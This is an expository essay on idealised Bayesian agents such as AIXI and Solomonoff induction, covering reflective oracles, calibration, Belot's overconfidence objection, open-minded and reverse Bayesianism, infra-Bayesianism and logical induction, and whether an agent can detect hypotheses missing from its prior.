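Such an agent can therefore give positive probability to a world that contains another agent of the same kind. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and supply a proof. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up showing each side about half the time.

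Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. John Nachbar proved that no class can meet several reasonable demands at once. One demand is that for every randomised policy in the class, there is also a deterministic policy in the class that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class fails this demand because it contains a policy that asks the oracle in round t what the tth machine would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic machine disagrees with it in some round.

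If the players do not know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough, because a dogmatic prior can still stop an agent from experimenting. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with such priors, neither of whom ever changes policy. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads and wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win every round by showing the opposite of the pattern.

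Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply approaches one.

### What the reflective class still omits

An agent that uses Leike and colleagues' limit-computable reflective oracle still gives the aliens' box a probability of zero, because no machine can solve the halting problem by consulting that oracle. If one could, another machine could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer "yes" to a question about its own output, without asking the question, and then output the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

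Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability law is computable with the help of some reflective oracle, since the rules don't fix the oracle's answers about machines that never output anything. A designer could therefore choose a different reflective oracle whose answers about those machines store the halting record, and the class would then include the aliens' box. But whichever oracle the designer picks, the class omits a deterministic device that always correctly outputs whether machines with access to that oracle halt. Turing's proof applies to these machines too, so none of them can imitate the device.

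The players must also share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The theory therefore shows that ideal agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not that agents built separately would have them.

### Bensinger's objection

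The writer Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI would misunderstand its place in the world even with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats its own reasoning as outside the environment, which Bensinger calls Cartesianism, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In his example, AIXI drops an anvil on its head to see what will happen, because it expects its percepts to continue whatever it does to its hardware.

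An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that death need not be a special case. A program can compute an environment that shows a black screen and gives the worst possible reward forever after the anvil falls. Damage that makes one action have the effect of another after a certain cycle is also computable, so AIXI can learn about it. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, might drop the anvil before finding out that it is dangerous.

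AIXI's class even contains environments that stop producing percepts, though Bensinger says standard Solomonoff inductors have no such hypotheses. These replies show that AIXI can predict many effects of damage, but not that it has a hypothesis in which the hardware under the anvil produces its choices. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)* also describes AIXI as a dualist and says that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

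Bensinger also points out that AIXI can never become convinced that AIXI exists. This is the computability problem again, which is separate from the problem of an agent treating itself as outside the world. An agent can have either problem without the other. Hutter's AIXItl is computable because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but it still treats itself as outside the world. It is also longer than the programs it considers, so it cannot represent itself exactly. Another agent could regard itself as a machine in a computable universe, understand what an anvil would do to it, and still give a halting oracle zero probability. A larger class of environments addresses the computability problem, but answering Bensinger's objection requires a different kind of hypothesis.

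### Agents that predict their own actions

In late 2025, Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory that uses hypotheses of this other kind. Their *embedded* agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent must therefore learn about itself the way it learns about everything else, and its own choices become evidence about other agents that resemble it.

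This changes what an agent does when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's move as independent of its own will defect, since defecting gives it a higher score whatever the copy does. An embedded agent might be 90 per cent confident that the copy will make the same choice. It then expects 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy.

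Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior favours such correlations without anyone adding them by hand. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both.

The theory needs a grain of truth to make the agents' predictions about each other consistent, and Meulemans and colleagues get one from reflective oracles. Their agents can therefore expect to meet others like themselves, but the choice of reflective oracle still determines whether the agents can believe in the aliens' box.

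## Whether a Bayesian agent can detect a gap in its own model class

Dai claimed in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent whose prior leaves out halting oracles will not eventually notice the omission. He gave an expected-utility maximiser with the universal prior as an example of a highly intelligent mind that cannot do philosophy. He thought that such a mind's failure to see that its prior is wrong would be evidence that the mind is defective, not that whether the prior is wrong is a matter of opinion.

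One reader asked why the agent would necessarily be unable to detect the gap. Another doubted that the prior could be "wrong", since an agent that loses money betting on a Busy Beaver sequence may not be trying to make money. A third answered that if the agent loses because it expects the wrong digits, the fault is in its beliefs. A standard inequality explains why the agent would see no reason to replace its prior, though Dai's post does not prove that it must miss this fault.

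### Why the agent prefers its own prior

Suppose someone offers the agent a different predictor ρ. The agent has to judge the offer with the probabilities it already has, which come from ξ. If its actions are fixed, it expects ρ to lose more bits than ξ over the next n percepts by

Σ ξ(x) · log₂(ξ(x) / ρ(x)), summed over every possible record x of n percepts.

Statisticians call this sum the *divergence* of ρ from ξ. It is never negative, because it equals minus the ξ-weighted average of log₂(ρ(x)/ξ(x)), and that average is at most zero. The logarithm curves downward, so the average is at most the logarithm of the ξ-weighted average of ρ(x)/ξ(x). This second average is at most the sum of all the ρ(x), which is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero.

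For example, suppose the agent gives the box an 80 per cent chance of being right about the next program, while ρ gives it 99 per cent. The agent expects to lose 0.72 bits on the answer and expects ρ to lose 1.34. If the box is always right, the agent will lose 0.32 bits and ρ only 0.01, but the agent cannot use this fact in its calculation until it has the answers.

The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities add up to one. ξ's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output, but we can count "no more percepts" as another possible outcome. If we ignore that outcome instead, the agent could recognise one improvement, which is to scale up its probabilities until they add up to one. Zero probabilities stay at zero after scaling, so this doesn't help the agent with the oracle.

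The same reasoning applies to rewards. AIXI's policy has the highest expected reward under ξ, so by AIXI's own calculation a successor with another prior could at best equal it. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an action rewrites its own code, but a Bayesian agent that could edit its prior would not expect better beliefs to increase its reward. It might still accept a new prior if someone offered it enough reward for switching, but it would not have learned that the old prior was wrong.

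### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

An agent could also compare its past forecasts with what happened. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30 per cent of the days when he forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for every other percentage. A forecaster is *coherent* if all his forecasts come from conditioning a single probability distribution. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated.

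The theorem covers any test set of days, provided that each day is chosen using only information available the day before. The test set could contain every Monday, or every day that follows a wet one. Let p be the proportion of these days on which it rains and q the average forecast for them. If the test set never stops growing, the forecaster gives probability one to p − q shrinking to zero.

To prove this, Dawid looks at the error on each selected day, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it does not. The day before, the forecaster always expects this error to average zero. Dawid divides the first error by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adds up the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most 1/4 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A running sum of this kind converges to a finite value with probability one,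 and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

All the probabilities in this proof are the forecaster's own. Suppose that each evening he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and that the maximum exceeds his figure on 80 of the next 100 days. Beforehand, he gave 80 or more such days a probability of less than one in a billion. He still gives even odds that the next maximum will exceed his new figure, because that figure already reflects everything he has seen, including his own record. If he then raises it because his earlier figures were so often too low, he is assigning two different probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid concludes that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent.

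Dawid found this hard to accept, because miscalibration is common among real forecasters and Cromwell's rule forbids giving a serious possibility a probability of zero. He noted that the problem would be harmless in a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users can modify or discard it once it conflicts with the facts. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as tentative too, although doing so breaks the rules of coherence and might not improve their forecasts. AIXI is also a constructed system, but its designers have to be the ones who treat its probabilities as tentative, and they must keep the power to replace the agent.

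In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked what finite run of data should persuade a forecaster that he is miscalibrated. A full prior specifies how he would respond to every possible run, so he has no obvious reason to respond differently when one of them occurs. Kadane added that no human could specify such a prior, since that would require anticipating every future discovery. His argument gives people a reason to revise their priors, because they may have failed to think of something, but this reason doesn't apply to AIXI, whose prior does specify a response to every record.

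Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no coherent prior is calibrated on every possible sequence, settling a question Dawid had left open. For any forecaster, we can describe a world in which the real chance of rain always differs from the forecast. For instance, it might rain on 80 per cent of the days to which he gives a 30 per cent chance.

A forecaster's certainty that he will be calibrated is justified if the true law belongs to his class and his prior covers it properly. AIXI's forecasts will then be calibrated with probability one under the true law as well as under its own prior. Lasting miscalibration is therefore a sign that the true law lies outside the class, which is why Dawid says that it discredits the whole model. The agent itself can't draw this conclusion, because it gave lasting miscalibration a probability of zero.

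### Belot's charge of overconfidence

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) turned this certainty into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. He imagines an agent that sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic. No finite stretch can settle whether the sequence is periodic, because every finite string has both periodic and non-periodic continuations. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about a property if, whatever the agent has seen, some further data would bring the property's probability to at least one half and other data would bring it below one half.

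For any open-minded prior, some sequences keep the agent's probability for a hypothesis from ever settling. We can build one by showing the agent digits that raise the probability to one half, then digits that lower it again, and repeating this forever. The universal prior M is open-minded about whether a sequence is computable, since digits that follow a program raise the probability that it is, and a long patternless stretch lowers it. Some sequences therefore make this probability rise and fall forever, but M assigns probability zero to the set of all such sequences.

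Belot also argues that such sequences are the typical case. He measures the size of a set with a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a growing string. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. An open-minded prior eventually settles on the right answer only on a meagre set of sequences. The same is true of any other open-minded method, but a Bayesian must also be certain of succeeding.

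Calibration is equally rare in this sense, according to Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). On each of her turns, the second player keeps adding digits, choosing a 1 whenever the forecast for a 1 is below one half and a 0 otherwise. She can always continue until the forecasts on one side of one half have been wrong by more than a quarter on average, and then she stops. Because she does this every turn, the forecasts are never calibrated on the finished sequence. Dai's adversary, which contradicts the universal predictor in every round, follows the same rule without an opponent to interrupt it.

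Brian Skyrms earlier argued that a Bayesian cannot sensibly ask why the real sequence should not be one on which she fails. As Zaffora Blando (2024) explains in *Pride and Probability*, the Bayesian gives the set of such sequences probability zero, and that probability is her own degree of belief, so she already believes that the real sequence is not one of them. This describes the agent's position accurately, but an onlooker with different beliefs can still ask the question.

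Other replies object to Belot's notion of size. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that his topological conditions are self-defeating, because they demand extreme prior opinions about matters such as the long-run frequency of an outcome. With probability one, a fair coin's share of heads settles at one half, but the sequences with this property form a meagre set, which counts as small in Belot's sense. A forecaster who expected whatever is typical in that sense would have to be certain that the share does not settle at one half. The reply succeeds against anyone who wants priors to follow this notion of size, but Belot also complains that an agent must give its own failure a probability of exactly zero, and that complaint doesn't depend on how common failure is.

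Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers that complaint by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. But according to Gong and colleagues (2021), the "modest" probabilities Elga proposes allow an agent to become certain of a false hypothesis. Elga's reply also does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's prior is an ordinary weighted sum over programs and obeys the rule.

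Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) holds that most of the worry disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. His *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) proposes a nonstandard theory of probability to express the idea that some hypotheses may always remain beyond the reach of finite evidence. Zaffora Blando finds that convergence is typical for several classes of question close to those that finite data can answer to any desired precision, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not typical.

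The aliens' box raises a different difficulty from the one Belot describes. The agent is certain that the box will eventually give a wrong answer, and this belief is right for every possible sequence of answers except h, the true record of which programs halt. A single sequence is as small a set of failures as an agent could have, but this failure matters because people can describe h in a sentence and the aliens claim to be selling it.

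### What the posterior does when every hypothesis is wrong

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly mild conditions, a posterior over a model class that lacks the truth concentrates on the members closest to the truth, meaning those with the lowest expected log loss per observation. His theorem applies to repeated independent observations, such as coin tosses.

Suppose an agent considers only two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. The real coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The fair-coin hypothesis has an average log loss of 1 bit per toss, and the 90 per cent hypothesis about 1.10 bits. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are about 1,260 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, so the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the coin is fair. Yet the probability of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses of a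 fair coin is only about 4 in 100,000.

A confident posterior does not show that the class contains the truth, because it measures only how probable each hypothesis is relative to the others. The posterior may also never settle. If the class contains only a coin that lands heads 25 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and the real coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally close to the truth. The agent then keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

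Berk's theorem does not apply directly to a halting oracle, because the oracle's answers are not independent coin tosses. AIXI's class also has no member closest to the oracle, because for every environment with a table of the first m digits of Ω, another has a longer table and answers more questions correctly. As the agent submits longer programs, its posterior moves from shorter tables to longer ones, which looks like ordinary learning to the agent.

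### Checks from outside the posterior

In the coin example, comparing the number of heads with what a fair coin would produce shows that something is wrong. According to Dawid, the statistician George Box proposed in 1980 that scientists should work this way, testing each Bayesian model against the data and replacing it when it no longer fits. Box's test measures the total probability the model gave in advance to results at least as unlikely as the one observed. With half the prior on each coin, results no more likely than 70 heads had a total probability of about 5 in 100,000.

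Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a related practice in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), in which the statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate new data sets, and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated data. In the coin example, about 8 simulated runs in 10,000 would have 70 heads or more, nearly all of them because the fitted model still assigns a small probability to the 90 per cent coin. Gelman and Shalizi argue that such checks are not Bayesian updating, because they can reject every model under consideration at once.

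A reviewer could also check the agent's log loss. If the agent gives the box a 90 per cent chance of being right about each program, it expects to lose about 47 bits over 100 answers, give or take about 10. If the box is right only 70 times, the agent loses 110 bits, far outside that range. If the box is right every time, the agent loses only 15 bits, which suggests that 90 per cent was too low.

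This check is useless when every forecast is 50 per cent, because the agent then loses exactly one bit whichever result occurs. The agent that was almost sure its coin was fair would lose about 100 bits on 100 tosses, as it expected, even though 70 were heads. A check can detect a fault only if the fault affects the quantity it measures. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who assumes independent tosses when each result depends on the one before. The overall frequency of 1s may match his forecasts perfectly, and the fault appears only when the results that follow a 1 are checked separately.

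Another way to test the agent is to pick a rival predictor ρ in advance and see whether it gains a large lead. The agent assigns a probability of at most 2^(−k) to ρ ever leading by k bits, so it considers a 20-bit lead less than a one-in-a-million chance. But a large lead doesn't by itself reveal a gap in the class, because if ρ is a complicated member of the class, the agent starts with a low weight on it and loses many bits before catching up. A gap would show itself in a lead that grew without limit. By the dominance theorem, only an uncomputable rival could gain such a lead over M, and no finite record can establish that a lead will keep growing without limit.

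### Counting wrong guesses

Neither the log-loss check nor a simple calibration test detects the gap on the sequence from Dai's adversary. The predictor's forecasts approach one half, so its loss is about one bit per round, which matches its expected loss. The forecasts pass the calibration test because nearly all of them are close to 50 per cent and about half the digits are 1s.

A reviewer who counts wrong guesses quickly notices the problem. The predictor gave each digit that appeared at most an even chance, so it gave 20 wrong guesses in a row a probability of less than one in a million. Many other 20-digit sequences are just as improbable, but the reviewer chose this test before seeing the data, and only one sequence makes every guess wrong. Belot's test, which separates forecasts above one half from those below, detects the same fault, because a 0 appears whenever the predictor rates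 a 1 slightly more likely than a 0.

The reviewer needs to know what the predictor guessed. If the predictor announces its guesses, scoring them is easy, but working them out from the digits alone would require a hypercomputer. Without the guesses, the digits pass every randomness test that a program can run, because M never gives them a higher probability than a fair coin would.

An AIXI agent playing the guessing game can see its own guesses, because they are actions recorded in its history. It can therefore learn that it always loses. Its model class contains a very short program that reads each guess and returns the opposite digit, and this program soon dominates the posterior. The agent then predicts every loss, so its model no longer conflicts with its observations. But the program describes an adversary that waits to see each guess, while the real adversary works out the guess in advance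 by hypercomputation. The agent concludes that changing its guess would not help, although it would win any round in which its guess differed from the one the adversary had calculated.

A failed check shows that the data are improbable under the agent's forecasts, but many faults could produce the same failure. Seventy heads in 100 tosses might come from a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, from a fair coin that someone swapped for a biased one halfway through, or from tosses that depend on each other. Similarly, a run of 1,000 wrong guesses might come from a hypercomputer, from an ordinary machine that happens to store the right 1,000 digits, or from a fault in the scoring. AIXI's class contains a program that prints any given finite record exactly, so the reviewer can't infer that the true law is uncomputable, let alone which uncomputable law it is. A method that revises the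 class after a failed check needs a further rule for choosing what to add.

The checks are least useful for the device in Dai's original story, a genuine halting oracle. The oracle does not respond to the agent's forecasts, and the agent soon predicts its answers so well that counting the wrong guesses would reveal almost nothing. The agent still incurs losses on longer programs, but it would expect the same losses if the aliens had filled in each new digit of a table by tossing a coin. Only a reviewer who already knew the digits of Ω could tell the difference.

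## Agents designed to allow for missing hypotheses

When a check shows that none of an agent's hypotheses fits the data, somebody has to decide which hypotheses to add and how much probability to give them. AIXI has no step for this. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for agents that add new hypotheses over time. AI researchers have instead tried starting the agent with beliefs broad enough to cover worlds that nobody has described in detail.

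### A share of the prior for "none of the above"

Probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities, but the statistician George Barnard thought that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. He raised this problem with Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. A common remedy is a *catch-all*, an extra hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended one in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, but he advised against giving it a numerical prior.

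Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turned this idea into a set of rules that they call open-minded Bayesianism. Each stated hypothesis is a probability law for the data, or a set of such laws, and the catch-all contains every other possible law. It therefore contains the law of a true halting oracle until somebody states that law. (In a footnote, they suggest that the computable laws might be enough, as in Solomonoff's theory. That would exclude the oracle again.)

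The catch-all has a prior, τ, but no definite likelihood. To calculate how probable the data are if "none of the above" is true, the agent would have to average over all the unstated laws, and it has no weights for them. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent of its prior to the hypothesis that the aliens' box guesses at random and 1 per cent to the catch-all. The box then answers 20 questions correctly. Random guessing gives this result a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The catch-all contains the true oracle, which gives it a probability of one, and also a box that always answers wrongly, which gives it zero. The likelihood x of the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1, so the posterior probability of random guessing is

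0.99 · 2^(−20) / (0.99 · 2^(−20) + 0.01 · x).

This is 100 per cent if x is 0 and about 0.009 per cent if x is 1.

The ratio between the posteriors of two stated hypotheses does not depend on x, because the denominator cancels. Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent therefore normally supposes that one of its stated hypotheses is true. When somebody states a new hypothesis, the agent takes a prior for it out of τ, computes its posterior from the evidence so far, and scales down the posteriors of the others by a common factor. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" a new theory from the catch-all.

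In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five test strips are positive, and she then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated. With equal priors, her probabilities change as follows.

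| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Posterior before the new idea | Posterior after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions taken | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| No precautions | 1 in 3,125 | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | none | 99.97% |

An agent of this kind could respond to the aliens' sales pitch in the same way, by taking a prior of one in a million for the oracle out of the catch-all. Every correct answer the box had already given would then count as evidence for the new hypothesis. But the agent would not think of the oracle by itself. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that very low likelihoods for all the stated hypotheses might prompt a search for another, but their model covers neither the search nor the decision to add a hypothesis.

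A computable agent can apply the rules, which are simple arithmetic, if it can calculate the probabilities that each hypothesis gives. For the oracle hypothesis, it can do this only for programs whose behaviour it already knows.

### When an open-minded agent still learns the truth

An ordinary Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the true law will, with probability one, learn to forecast correctly. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded agent will also do so once someone has proposed the true law. It will if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If false hypotheses keep arriving, Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules do not guarantee it.

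The failure is clearest when the rules let the agent choose any posterior for a new hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the agent already has this hypothesis. Every so often, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a posterior of 20 per cent. Even if the agent puts the other 80 per cent on the true hypothesis, its forecast for tails is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28 instead of 0.1. If this happens infinitely often, the forecasts never converge to 0.1.

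Limiting the total prior available to new hypotheses does not solve the problem. Suppose the coin is fair, and after 40 tosses a newcomer arrives that gives probability one to the exact sequence observed. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of 2^(−40), so even with a prior of one in a million, the newcomer is now ahead by about a million to one and can badly distort the next forecast. Later tosses discredit it, but another newcomer can then arrive that fits the longer record perfectly. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that newcomers collect too much probability. Earman had worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them a chance.

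*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that the universal prior gives a low weight to a new hypothesis that simply stores the data, because storing them makes its program longer. Storing 40 patternless tosses adds about 40 bits to the program, which cancels the advantage of predicting them. But the oracle has no program, so assigning priors by program length again gives it a prior of zero.

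Sterkenburg and de Heide's own solution, borrowed from the theory of prediction with expert advice, prevents old data from counting for or against a new hypothesis. They set the hypothesis's likelihood on the past data equal to the probability that the agent itself gave those data as they came in. When the hypothesis is added, its posterior therefore equals its prior. Since all these priors come from one limited reserve of probability, new hypotheses can no longer keep gaining large shares by fitting data they were designed to fit.

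They prove that if somebody states the true law, this agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities, with probability one under that law. The theorem holds for any rule that generates new hypotheses in response to the data, though the exact set of sequences on which the agent succeeds depends on that rule. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the agent's forecasts of the distant future also converge.

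Their argument also shows that if the true law is added late with a prior of p, the agent's log loss from then on can exceed that of the true law by at most log₂(1/p) bits, or about 20 bits for a prior of one in a million. The dominance theorem gives the same kind of bound for M, but here the hypothesis does not have to be in the mixture from the start. It also does not have to be computable, so the bound covers the law on which the box answers every question correctly.

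The drawback is that the agent ignores evidence that people would use. The food inspector would assign a probability of only one third to the strips being contaminated, despite the five positive results. A sixth positive result would move the odds to 5 to 2 in favour of contamination. Similarly, an agent that first considered the oracle hypothesis after the box had passed a thousand tests would not count any of those tests as evidence for it.

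### Keeping the old ratios when awareness grows

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule in 2013 by studying choice. They considered a person who discovers an action or outcome she had never thought of, and set out conditions on how her choices before and after the discovery should relate. If she meets these conditions, she acts as if she had probabilities and the discovery left the ratios between the old ones unchanged. Karni and Vierø called this *reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule keeps the ratios when possibilities are added, just as conditioning keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities when others are removed.

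Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the aliens' box contains a very fast computer, a 30 per cent chance that it contains a stored table, and a 10 per cent chance that the box has been right by luck. Somebody then explains what a halting oracle is, and the agent gives a 5 per cent chance to the box containing one. The other three probabilities fall to 57, 28.5 and 9.5 per cent, so the computer is still twice as likely as the table.

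Statisticians do much the same when they add a model to a comparison. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes this using Lindley's term, "extending the conversation", and stresses that the new model leaves the ratios between the old ones unchanged.

The rule does not determine the 5 per cent, so an agent could obey it and give the oracle one part in a trillion, or zero. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a person suspect in advance that there are outcomes she can't yet describe, but the descriptions still have to come from discoveries outside the theory. A computable agent can easily do the rescaling. As with open-minded Bayesianism, the difficulty is calculating what the new hypothesis predicts.

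Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a discovery can give someone good reason to change the old ratios. Before the food inspector thinks of contaminated strips, for example, she gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million to the claim that the kitchen takes precautions. Afterwards she is almost sure that the strips are contaminated, in which case their results are not evidence about the kitchen. If she began with even odds on the precautions, she should return to roughly even odds. The ratio between "precautions taken, and the strips work" and "no precautions, and the strips work" stays the same, but the ratio between the simpler claims she started with changes. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to choose which descriptions of the old possibilities should keep their ratios, and the inspector could see the right choice only after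 she had the new idea.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel for agents that cannot assume realizability. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that each hypothesis is a set of probability laws instead of a single law. The set must be convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. For each plan π, the agent finds the lowest expected reward that any law P in the set S allows, and it chooses the plan for which this figure is highest:

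max over π of (min over P in S of the expected reward from π under P).

Suppose the agent sees 100 bits, one at a time, and knows only that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The set S contains every law that obeys this rule, whatever that law implies about the odd-numbered bits. Before each bit, the agent can pass or bet on the bit's value, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Any fixed bet on an odd bit could lose under some law in S, so the agent passes. It then bets that the even bit will match the odd bit it just saw, which wins under every law in S. This plan earns exactly 50, even if the odd bits are the digits of Ω or come from an adversary.

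An ordinary Bayesian might think each odd bit has a 60 per cent chance of being a 1. She bets on 1 every time and expects to earn 10 from the odd bits and 50 from the even ones. If every odd bit is 0, she loses 50 on them and finishes with nothing.

Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set, in effect treating the odd bits as coin tosses. Kosoy replied that this brings back the ordinary Bayesian problem that guarantees generally depend on the prior matching the truth. A wrong assumption about the odd bits can also prevent the agent from learning about the even ones.

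For example, suppose 90 per cent of the odd bits are 1s, and each even bit has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the one before it. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. The first is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The second is right about the odd bits but gives each even bit only a 60 per cent chance of repeating. The average log loss per pair of bits is about 1.47 bits for the first hypothesis and 1.26 for the second. If the agent starts out considering them equally likely, then after 100 typical pairs it considers the second more than a million times as likely as the first, so it settles on the wrong forecast for the even bits.

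The universal prior performs better than this small example suggests. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that if we rescale M so that its probabilities add up to one, it learns any exact computable rule for the even bits, no matter how disorderly the odd bits are. They also showed that M can fail to learn such a rule without the rescaling.

An infra-Bayesian agent also needs a special rule for learning. If it only conditioned every law in the set on what it had seen, it might later prefer a different plan from the one it had chosen earlier for the same circumstances. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by recording, for each law, the reward the agent would have received in the outcomes that did not happen. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in other terms.

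If the real environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst case it calculated. The agent does not add hypotheses as it runs, so its designer has to include sets broad enough that one of them contains the real environment. If none of them does, the guarantee does not apply. The set of all laws contains every environment, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure against any opponent. In the betting game this is zero, which the agent can get by passing every time.

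For the aliens' box, a designer could include as a hypothesis the set of all environments in which the box answers "halts" whenever the submitted program halts. The set leaves open how the box answers for programs that run forever, so it contains both the true oracle and a useless box that always answers "halts". An agent with this hypothesis could rely completely on the answer "never halts", since a program that halted would have received the other answer. However, because the box might be the useless one, an agent that judges by the worst case would use it if it were free but would not pay for it.

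A more specific set would justify buying the box. Suppose again that the box costs 10, each right answer earns 1, each wrong answer costs 1, and the agent has 1,000 questions. If the hypothesis is that at least 900 of the answers will be right, the worst-case profit is 900 − 100 − 10 = 790. The agent buys the box without deciding whether it is an oracle, a table or a fast computer.

Whether a computable agent could work this way depends on the sets. A program can easily find the worst case in the betting game, but not for every set a designer could describe. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much reward agents of this kind lose while learning, for a broad class of problems in which each decision has a set of possible laws. They did not address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.

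### Probabilities for sentences

In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai suggested that the difficulty of using a prior nobody can calculate might be a case of mathematical uncertainty, and that one general solution might cover both. A person can be unsure whether a program halts even though the answer follows from the program's rules. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not allow this kind of doubt because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically.

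In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of such doubts called *logical induction*. In it, a program assigns probabilities to sentences of a formal language and revises them every day as it proves more theorems. Garrabrant and his colleagues treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. They require that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

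Suppose the program prices "this program halts" at 0.8 for each of a long, easily listed series of programs, all of which halt. A trader could buy one ticket at a time, wait for the listed program to halt, collect 1 and buy the next. It would make 0.2 each time, and it could stop if it ever lost. If this could continue for ever, the prices would break the requirement, so the program must learn to raise them, even for programs it has not yet had time to run.

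Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that meets the requirement. They prove that its probability for each sentence converges, that the final values obey the laws of probability, and that any sentence the axioms do not refute gets a final probability above zero. These final probabilities strictly dominate the universal prior M.

This theory can represent the aliens' claim directly. If the language includes a symbol for the box's answers, one finite sentence can state that the box answers "halts" for exactly those programs that halt, even though no program can produce those answers. The axioms do not refute this sentence, even when combined with any finite record of correct answers, so its final probability given that record is positive, whereas AIXI's probability for the same claim is zero. If the box says that a program never halts and the program then halts, the sentence's probability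 falls to zero.

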